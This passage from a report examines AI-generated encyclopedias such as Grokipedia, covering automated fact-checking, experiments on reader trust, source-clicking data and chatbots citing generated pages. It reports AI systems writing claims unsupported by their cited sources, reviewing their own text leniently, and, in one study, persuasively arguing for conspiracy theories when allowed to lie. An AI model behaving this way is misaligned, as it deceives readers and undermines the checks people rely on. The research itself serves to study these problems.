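G15 would miss most of those articles, because their citations look sensible until someone opens the source. Pangram may have missed other AI-written articles or flagged some that students wrote themselves. People also cite sources that do not support what they write. Experts who compared Wikipedia with WikiCrow found this in about a quarter of Wikipedia's statements on genes. Still, in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education's staff found that checking these articles took longer than researching and writing them would have.

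Small language editions have far fewer people to do this work. The Greenlandic Wikipedia, with about 1,500 articles, is an extreme case. According to a September 2025 report in MIT Technology Review, the edition's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it, many of them with machine translation. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and the committee responsible for languages agreed.

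Open edit histories and rules like English Wikipedia's would not have saved the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Anyone could have corrected its figure for Canada's population, but hardly any Greenlandic speakers were there to notice the error. The harm can also spread beyond the site. Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text in many small languages, and developers train translation systems on it, so bad translations can end up in the training data for later systems.

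### Automatic checking

If people can't check generated text fast enough, a model could compare each claim with its source. Longterm Wiki already does this, and its checker found real differences between claims and the studies they cited. The same method would probably have caught Grokipedia's claim that Feist's father died in 2021, which cited an article from 2017. It would also suit the students' articles whose sources did not contain the cited information, if the program can get past any paywalls.

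A checker that only compares claims with their cited sources would miss other errors. "Bill Adair managed the Chicago White Sox" agrees with a source about the baseball coach, so the checker would also have to work out which Bill Adair the page is about. "Keir Starmer is prime minister" agrees with any newspaper from June 2026, so the checker would have to look for evidence newer than the source in the footnote. The comparison also wouldn't show what the article has left out or whether the source itself is wrong.

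Models have also helped to find mistakes in Wikipedia. Bayer, the editor who reviewed the WikiCrow study, had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for errors in each day's featured article on Wikipedia's home page. Bjork-James reports that it suggested 56 errors over a month and that Bayer confirmed 38 of them. The confirmed errors average more than one per article, even though Wikipedia's editors rate these articles among their best. Wikipedia can therefore be wrong when researchers use it to judge generated pages.

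About a third of GPT-5's suggestions were not confirmed, which is a manageable number when one person is checking one article a day. It becomes a serious problem at a larger scale, especially if errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a wiki's claims are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong ones but also objects to 5% of the correct ones. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
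|---|---|---|
| Checker objects | 18 | 49 |
| Checker does not object | 2 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The checker flags 67 claims, of which 18 (27%) are false. Deleting every flagged claim would remove almost three correct statements for each false one. If people reviewed the flagged claims instead, they would spend most of their time on correct ones, but they would have only 67 claims to read instead of 1,000 and would still find nine in ten of the errors.

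The cost of checking depends mainly on the size of the wiki. Suppose the checker reads 8,000 tokens of source text for each claim, at a price of $1 per million tokens. Checking a page with 100 claims would cost 80 cents, compared with the $3 to $6 that Longterm Wiki spends on writing a basic page. The same check would cost about $4.8 million for Grokipedia's six million articles and, at the error rates above, produce about 40 million objections. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need about 1,700 years to review them.

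A site could first check the pages people read and the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as medicine doses or accusations against living people. DiResta and Robertson found that a small share of Grokipedia's pages gets most of the views, while millions of minor pages get none. Repeating the checks also matters, because a claim that was correct in April may be wrong by July.

Wikipedia's parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, has chosen a similar division of labour. Its AI strategy prioritises tools that help volunteers find and deal with problems, and leaves the writing to people. In Bayer's test, GPT-5 could not change articles, so its 18 unconfirmed suggestions took up some of his time but did not reach readers.

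### Why a model is a weak reviewer of its own text

Musk said in October 2025 that he had asked xAI to have Grok go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, correct their mistakes and add context. EDMO explains that the label "fact-checked by Grok" refers to this process and gives the number of weeks since the check. The label's meaning is less clear now that Grok has also rewritten many of those articles and added millions more, because on those pages it is checking its own work.

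Review works best when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose a model writes 20 false claims. An independent reviewer who misses one error in ten would leave two. If the reviewer would make ten of the same mistakes itself, it would accept those ten and miss one of the others, leaving 11. Two copies of the same model share their training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If they also use the same search results, a page about the wrong Bill Adair can mislead both.

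Queen and Zou found that models also tend to prefer their own output. The Tow Center's figures show no sign of this in Grok's decisions on edits, but they cover proposed changes. A model could be strict about additions but too lenient with existing text, as the errors in Adair's own article suggest.

Self-review can still work when the model has the source and a specific question to answer. The systems Zyskind tested, for example, rejected most of their own false descriptions of papers. Using a different model as the checker would further reduce the risk of shared mistakes, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some false beliefs. xAI has not disclosed whether Grok compares each sentence with its source or only rereads the article, so readers can't tell which kind of check the label refers to.

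## What experiments show about readers' trust

Readers who can't tell what kind of check a label refers to might distrust the page. Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, But It Might Divide Us More* argues that people are not gullible, because they use their existing beliefs to decide which sources to trust, and that most exposure to misinformation online is among a small group who seek it out. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone who opens a generated page will believe it. But existing beliefs don't help readers much in judging whether a page has the right date for the death of a singer's father or the right details of a baseball coach's career, and many errors on generated pages are of this kind.

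Randomised experiments assign each reader a version of a text by chance, so a consistent difference in trust between the groups must come from the versions. No published experiment appears to have tested readers on Grokipedia or another AI-generated encyclopedia. The closest evidence comes from experiments on search summaries, chatbot answers and short texts.

### Trust and discrimination

Readers can trust a text less without getting better at spotting its errors. Trust is how readily they believe its claims overall, while discrimination is how much more readily they believe true claims than false ones.

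Suppose a page makes 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false. A reader with no help believes 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. If the doubtful claims are flagged instead, the reader still believes 90% of the true claims but only 30% of the false ones.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Claims judged correctly |
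|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 83 of 100 |
| General warning | 63 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 67 of 100 |
| Flag on doubtful claims | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 88 of 100 |

The general warning leads the reader to reject two false claims, but also 18 true ones. It would be more useful on a page where most claims were false. Researchers who measured only trust would count the warning as a success, because the reader became more sceptical. To measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to show them both and compare their reactions.

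### References in search answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured trust among 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search summaries, and everyone saw the same wording.

One group saw the plain answers and knew that AI had written them. Four other groups also knew this but saw additions such as links to references. The researchers told a sixth group that the answers did not come from AI, and formatted them like ordinary search results. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

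| Difference from the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Account of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects are small. The 0.09-point rise in average trust from links is equivalent to nine readers in a hundred giving a score one point higher and the rest not changing theirs. The helpfulness figures were random numbers, and the near-zero result combines the high and low ones. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the figure was low than when it was high, so other people's supposed approval influenced readers more than references did.

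Some participants saw answers in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid, but their experiment changed only one link per answer, so it does not show how people would react if every reference were bad.

Google's answer on how governments fight inflation wrongly included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and one of its references was an article about deflation. The researchers left this answer unchanged. Links significantly raised readers' trust in it, as they did on only two other subjects. This is only one question, but the error closely resembles a common fault in generated articles, which is to cite a real and respectable source that does not support the text.

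### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people ended up believing the right things, which the trust scores don't show. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which got half of them wrong. Some of Theta's answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

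| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible. Comparing the rows is more informative.

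Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. They probably helped because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted wrong answers. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Most participants never opened a source, so the benefit came from the minority who did.

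The links on a generated page may be less useful because some lead to a source about the wrong person or to another generated page. Kim and colleagues did not test sources like these.

The version of Theta that would leave people best informed depends on how often Theta is right. In the experiment, half of its answers were wrong, and people got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If 95% of Theta's answers were right and people agreed with them at the same rates, the order would reverse, with 71% right for sources and 75% for explanations. Persuasive writing does less harm, and may even help, when nearly all of it is true. But people would still accept 83% of the wrong answers that came with explanations. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because people might behave differently with a more accurate chatbot.

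Contradictions were another clue that an answer was wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

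Seven in ten still agreed, even though each explanation was a single paragraph of at most 180 words. Kim and colleagues warn that readers may miss contradictions in longer or more technical text. In Grokipedia's SpaceX article, for example, the contradictory statements were in different sections, so anyone who read only one of those sections would have missed the contradiction.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make them more accurate. In the experiment with Theta, people who saw only a wrong answer rated their confidence in their final answer at 4.92 out of 7, and those who also saw an explanation rated it at 5.47. Padding may therefore make a page more convincing as well as slower to read, although neither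 experiment used anything as long as an encyclopedia article.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues required people to choose an answer, but readers of a reference work can also decide that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants had that option. The researchers designed difficult questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong.

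Access to this advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions but were right about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people relied on the AI less and said "I don't know" more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

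The experiments deliberately gave participants wrong advice, so they can't show whether AI makes people worse informed on average. They are most relevant to subjects on which a model is likely to guess. For example, Wikipedia may have no article on a village school, so a reader learns that the information is hard to find, while a generated encyclopedia may have a full page with an invented opening year. If readers respond as these participants did, many who would otherwise have rightly said they didn't know the year will give the false one.

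Conspiracy theories are a better test of the argument that people resist false claims, because many people already have opinions about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

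The models could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracies, and arguing the true side gave them no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against. However, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

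An encyclopedia page does not answer a reader's objections, and most of its errors are accidental, so it may be less persuasive than a model instructed to win an argument. But the people who heard the false claims in this experiment also received the corrections. Readers who leave an encyclopedia page with a false belief usually have no reason to return to check whether someone has corrected the error.

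### Labels that reveal AI authorship

Telling readers that AI wrote a text might make them more careful. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 261 people in Japan. Each participant read four of 18 texts, which included an encyclopedia entry about an animal, a news report and a letter to a friend. Participants rated the supposed author's trustworthiness, competence, likability and other qualities, then rated the author again after learning how much of the text AI had written or edited, from none to all of it.

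Ratings fell more when a larger share of the text was written by AI. The drop in trust was greatest for personal messages such as thank-you letters, where readers felt the writer had been insincere. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. Together, the share of AI text, the type of text and familiarity with AI explained about a fifth of the variation in how much the ratings changed.

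Readers were divided over the use of AI in factual texts. In comments on the encyclopedia entry, news report and instruction manual, 39 questioned the author's credibility or expertise, and 36 considered the use of AI appropriate or saw no reason to change their rating. One reader objected that it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". This is a sensible concern, because the facts in a reference work need to be checked.

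The shares of AI writing that people were shown were fictional. GPT-4o wrote all 18 texts, and a person made only small corrections to the translations. When the researchers said that a text contained no AI writing, many readers praised the author's skill and sincerity. They were responding to the label, since the text had not changed.

Participants also rated an imagined person. A reader who thinks less of someone for using AI to write an encyclopedia entry may still believe every fact in it. Grokipedia's articles have no human author to judge, so this experiment may not show how people would react to them.

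Other experiments find that people like AI writing at least as much as human writing when it has no label. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared pairs of literary passages and chose the one that better matched a given style. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time, slightly more than chance. Labels changed their choices, and also those of AI models given the same task. The models chose the AI passage 49% of the time without labels and 64% of the time when it was falsely labeled as human-written. A model that grades a wiki's pages could therefore be biased by information about who wrote them.

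These findings are compatible, because some experiments vary the text and others vary the label. Suppose readers rate their trust in an unlabelled generated article at 5.3 out of 7 and in an unlabelled human-written article at 5.0, and an AI label lowers the score by 0.5. Researchers who used no labels would find that people prefer the generated text. Researchers who added the label to the generated article would see its score fall to 4.8 and find that disclosure reduces trust.

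The label seems to matter less for factual text than for personal messages. In Li and Aral's experiment, trust in AI search was only 0.04 points lower than trust in ordinary search. That difference may be due to chance, because one at least as large arose 27% of the time when they repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random on a computer. Their summary still says that people trust AI search less. The difference in willingness to share was larger, at 0.14 points, and passed the same check. People may hesitate to send a friend an AI answer even when they believe it.

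A general AI label would also be a poor way to help readers find errors, because it applies equally to every sentence, like the general warning in the example of 100 claims. Someone who reads Grokipedia's text in a chatbot's answer may not see the label at all.

### Marking doubtful claims

A more precise approach is to mark the least certain parts of a text. Li and Aral showed one group answers with green highlighting on statements that had valid references and orange on claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence. Another version had only the orange marks, and trust in it was 0.34 points lower. Some of that loss may have been justified, since the evidence for the orange claims was mixed. But people rated the whole answer, so it is unclear whether they doubted the orange claims in particular.

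In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested uncertainty marks at three levels of detail. They had 192 American graduates, who had used language models and did not work in medicine, each answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no marks. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, separate scores for the steps in its argument, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open links and search the web.

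| Uncertainty marks | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading on words, the most detailed kind of mark, made participants more trusting. It raised agreement by about 6 percentage points whether the answer was right or wrong, so participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the three kinds of mark significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy appeared to drop with a single score, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

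The scores may have been too poor to help. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident, and they deliberately used ordinary scores rather than choosing good ones. The shading on each word showed how likely the model had been to pick it, which is a weak guide to truth. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big" when the fact is certain, and may give a false date a high probability.

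Scores on each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, which seems reasonable when about a third of the answers were wrong. But these participants also checked less. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less often. The researchers suggest that people could judge the answer from the scores without looking elsewhere. However, accuracy did not improve, so the scores were not an adequate substitute for outside evidence. A wiki that puts a score beside every claim could likewise discourage readers from opening its references.

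A much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested simpler labels on 5,151 American users of AI in June 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which makes a chatbot. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with no label, with icons for its sources, or with some indication of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or a sentence saying that experts agreed.

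People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as a starting drug dose that was five times too high and advice to water a snake plant every day.

Among people who saw an indication of confidence, those who saw high confidence rated accuracy 0.15 points higher than those who saw low confidence. The confidence shown did not depend on whether the answer was right, yet it affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The two effects also appeared to be independent. If right answers had always been shown with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, their ratings would have differed by about 0.3 points. With the labels reversed, people would have rated right and wrong answers about equally.

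These labels can therefore help readers only as far as they are accurate. This matters for Longterm Wiki's letter grades and importance scores, which readers may use to decide what to believe.

Readers may also misunderstand what a label means. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about confidence scores. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she would not need to. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is. A wiki could avoid some of the confusion by stating the specific problem, such as "the cited article does not give this date".

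Finally, the researchers told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust in the chatbot rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and the kind of label no longer made a significant difference. Encyclopedia readers seldom get this feedback, so they may go on trusting a site that has misled them several times.

### From short answers to reference pages

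Most of these experiments used answers of a few sentences or paragraphs, and many of the answers were wrong. An encyclopedia article can run to thousands of words with only a few false claims. Readers who find several correct facts may become less careful before they reach an error, or never read the section that contains it. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong cannot measure either effect.

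The participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake. Li and Aral paid everyone $2.40 however carefully they read, and half of the participants finished all nine questions in about 11 minutes or less. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewards and penalties made people more cautious, so someone looking up a medicine for a sick relative may read more critically than these participants did, though someone settling an argument about a film may read less critically. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 39% gave the subject's importance as a reason for checking an answer, while only 14 people said they always checked.

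In other ways, experiments probably make people more careful than usual. Li and Aral had to warn participants that some of the information might be fictitious. Villavicencio and colleagues put links and a search box next to every answer, and their questions had a right answer. The extra care could still wear off. Li and Aral's participants who saw references spent longer than other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later faded. People who read the same wiki every week could get used to its footnotes in the same way.

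What readers learn is a separate question from what they trust. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that readers learned less from a news story that AI had repeatedly retold, but did not compare people who read a generated article with people who searched the web and put the information together themselves. People who search might remember more because of the effort, or miss facts that a good article would have included.

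A direct test would give people Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on the same subject, including subjects on which each is known to contain errors. Participants would bring their own question and could open sources or leave the page, as they would at home. A week later, the researchers would ask participants what they remembered and how sure they were. They would ask about both the false claims and nearby true ones, to distinguish a group that had read more carefully from one that had only become suspicious of everything.

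## How people and other AI systems use generated reference pages

Nobody has run that test, but traffic estimates and browsing records show some of the ways people use AI-written text outside experiments. They visit Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia, and they seldom open the sources for a generated answer. Some people encounter Grokipedia's claims without visiting the site, because chatbots cite its pages.

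### Grokipedia's readers

DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate by the web traffic company Similarweb that Grokipedia received 6.7 million visits in June 2026. That made it the world's 11,022nd most popular website. Most of its six million pages have few readers or none.

Other measures give very different results. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) estimates how many page views each encyclopedia gets from search engines, using data from Ahrefs, the search analytics company Law works for. Grokipedia also keeps its own view count for every page, which programs can request but the site doesn't show to readers.

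| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Visits to the whole site in June 2026 | 6.7 million |
| Ahrefs | Monthly page views from search engines, March 2026 | 1.3 million (Wikipedia: 2.1 billion) |
| Grokipedia's counter | Views of the page on Barack Obama from October 2025 to August 2026 | 83 million |

Views of Obama's page average about 9 million a month over the period, more than Similarweb's estimate for the entire site. The months before June may have been much busier, but the counter probably also includes programs that fetch pages without anyone reading them. It shows only 16 million views for the page on Musk, and it seems unlikely that five times as many people used Musk's encyclopedia to read about Obama.

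The Ahrefs figure leaves out anyone who follows a link from X or types in the address, so it understates the site's readership. It does show that people rarely reach Grokipedia by searching, since Wikipedia gets more than 1,600 page views from search engines for every one that Grokipedia gets. Grokipedia's search traffic had already fallen to half its peak by March. Stan Ventures, a search marketing agency, reports that by April the site ranked in Google's top three results for 7,103 search terms, down from a peak of 25,172.

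### How often people open the sources

No published study seems to have recorded how often Grokipedia's readers open its footnotes. The best evidence on whether readers open source links concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language model writes at the top of many search pages. Like Grokipedia's articles, these summaries are generated text with links to sources, but they are much shorter.

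Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

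The 1% is approximate. Pew recorded at most three sources for each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted every click on it as a click on the summary. Pew also collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

People may click less on pages with summaries because the searches that lead to those pages are different. Summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, some of which need only a short answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pew data, controlling for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers acknowledge that observational data can't establish what caused them.

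In an experiment from early 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
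| Clicks to outside websites per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per 100 searches | 63 | 66 |
| Searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

The extension changed nothing on searches that did not trigger an overview, so, as expected, the two groups behaved much the same on them. On searches that did trigger one, overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%, or 39.8% in the researchers' later figures. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page.

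People clicked more often in this experiment than in Pew's data, perhaps because the experiment covered only active desktop users and counted every click rather than just the next page visited. But they rarely opened the sources cited in the overviews. Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to the 38 clicks in the table, people opened about three cited sources per 100 searches.

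Wikipedia also appears to have lost some readers to Google's AI Overviews. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that the overviews cut Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%, although Google disputes the measure.

Pew's figures show that most people who read a generated summary never see the text it cites, so they would miss any fault that shows only when someone opens the source. They aren't necessarily careless. Someone who wants to know the height of a mountain may recognise the answer, or may go straight to a site they already trust, which Pew would have recorded as leaving Google. People who do click may want to read more rather than check the summary.

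Readers sometimes have no source to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of the overviews (9%) cited no source. These tended to answer longer, more complex and riskier questions, where a patient would have most reason to check. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that most of ChatGPT's answers to logged-out free users involved no web search.

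### What people say about checking

Surveys of the public and of students do not seem to have covered how often people check generated reference pages. The nearest evidence is Warren and colleagues' survey, in which hardly any American users of AI said they always checked its answers. People may therefore be fairly honest about how little they check in general, even if they can't describe their behaviour in detail.

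Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that people are unlikely to estimate accurately how often they open sources. People whose AI overviews had disappeared made 60% more clicks to outside sites on the affected searches than people who still saw them. Yet after two weeks, more than 95% of participants in both groups said they had noticed no change in Google or were unsure. The groups also gave almost identical ratings for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find.

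General attitudes toward AI tools were a better guide. Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were using these tools to find information. When overviews were visible, the more comfortable half made 14 fewer outside clicks per 100 affected searches than the other half. When the extension hid the overviews, the difference shrank to about one click. People who like AI tools are apparently about as willing as others to visit websites, but more willing to stop at a summary.

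Even researchers, whose work depends on checking sources, do not always do so carefully. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, 87.2% of whom used AI tools in their work. Of those who reviewed other people's papers, 76.7% said they did not check the references thoroughly. The sample is small, but other evidence is consistent with it. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a scan of submissions to a leading AI conference, which found 50 reviewed papers with at least one invented reference that no reviewer had flagged.

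Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security published between 2020 and 2025, and found invalid ones in 1.07% of the papers. That share rose by 80.9% in 2025. Reviewers who expect references to be real are still usually right, so they have little reason to check.

### Reading a wiki through another model

In an online post, the developer of Longterm Wiki suggests that readers can have their own language model go through the site and summarise the parts that interest them. This could save a lot of time on a wiki with hundreds of pages. But the warning about uncited percentages appears in that same post, so a model that reads only the wiki can't pass it on.

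A warning on the page may not reach the reader either. Suppose a page gives a project a 30% chance of success and adds that a model guessed the figure with low confidence and that nobody has reviewed it since March. Someone who asks a chatbot how likely the project is to succeed may be told only "about 30%", with a link to the page. This answer matches the page, but it makes a guess look like a finding. The reader would have to follow the link to discover this, and the browsing data suggest that few people would.

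The position of a caveat probably affects whether it reaches the person asking the question. A model answering a question about one project doesn't fetch a notice on the home page, and it may miss one at the top of the project's page if the software retrieves only the paragraph with the figure. A caveat in the same sentence as the figure will at least reach the model, although the model may still omit it. Hedges were among the first details to disappear in Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiment. Nobody seems to have measured how often models keep the caveats from generated wikis in their answers.

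A second model can also help a reader check a page more carefully. It could list every uncited figure on the page, or open the cited sources and compare them with the text. Models are fairly good at such specific tasks, but the reader has to think to ask for them. If the reader asks for a summary of the interesting parts, the model may leave out the caveats.

Readers who use a conversational system also seem to visit fewer websites. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. Across all searches, this group made 36 outside clicks per 100 searches, compared with 52 for people who used Google as usual. Many people in the group removed the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to rely on a chatbot.

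### Grokipedia in other systems' answers

People can also come across Grokipedia's claims in another model's answers without having chosen to read Grokipedia. Ahrefs keeps a database of millions of questions and the answers that AI systems gave to them. In March 2026, Law found 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia in it and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. The gap in search traffic is far larger, so Grokipedia's claims have a wider reach in AI answers than its number of visitors would suggest.

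Most of the citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Storyboard18 relays an earlier count from The Verge, in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 263,000 of 13.6 million answers, or 1.9%. It cited English Wikipedia about 2.9 million times, or about 11 times as often. Gemini cited Grokipedia about 8,600 times, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited it twice.

These numbers depend on which questions the analysts ask. Profound, another analytics company, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Part of the difference arises because Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted citations, and one answer can contain many citations. With 15 citations in each answer, Ahrefs's 1.9% of answers would be about 0.13% of citations. That is still at least six times Profound's estimate, so the two companies must also have used different sets of questions,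 neither of which is a record of what the public asked.

The citations were spread over roughly 95,000 Grokipedia pages, an average of fewer than three each. According to an analyst quoted in The Verge's report, AI systems use the site mostly for definitions and other uncontroversial facts, and tend to use it for narrow questions. An obscure page can therefore affect AI answers even if hardly anyone visits it, and systems may rely on Grokipedia most where few other sources exist to contradict it. Google's AI Overviews usually listed it beside several other sources, but ChatGPT sometimes listed it among its first sources.

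OpenAI responded that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and has safeguards against harmful or misleading content. It added that citations let users "explore and assess the reliability of sources directly". Citations do allow this, but they protect only people who open the sources, and the evidence from Google suggests that few do. Perplexity said it focused on accuracy and the quality of sources. Anthropic declined to comment on the record, and Google and xAI had not commented.

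Grokipedia's share may have fallen since then. Stan Ventures reports that Grokipedia's citations in AI Overviews declined along with its Google rankings in February and March, and that ChatGPT had stopped citing it before that decline was complete. The claim about ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with Law's finding in early March that ChatGPT was one of the main sources of citations, unless his total included many older answers. More recent evidence on ChatGPT is encouraging, though indirect. Southern reports that in October 2026 government health, research and regulatory sites had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, while sites that explain a subject second-hand had fallen. Grokipedia isn't among the five most cited websites named in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025).

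Citation counts also miss some uses of a page. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that the citations a system displays are not a complete record of what it retrieved. A chatbot could take a fact from Grokipedia and cite only another page that states the same fact, so the reader would not know that a generated encyclopedia was involved.

Grokipedia is a small part of the AI-written text that these systems use. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four systems 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, the AI detector that Wiki Education used on student articles. Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages it could examine as AI-generated.

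| System | Share of cited sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares may be higher. When the researchers tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it classified about 31% of them as human-written. It made no mistakes on 200 texts known to be human-written. The study did not check whether the AI-generated pages were accurate. Wikipedia was the most cited website, and government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most cited sites. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes another audit, by Kakimov and colleagues, in which AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones on questions about subjects such as health and money, even when the documents ranked equally well in search.

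### How a claim can become its own evidence

When AI systems both write pages and use them as sources, a claim can support itself. Suppose no website gives the opening year of a village school.

1. A model writing an encyclopedia page guesses that the school opened in 1920.
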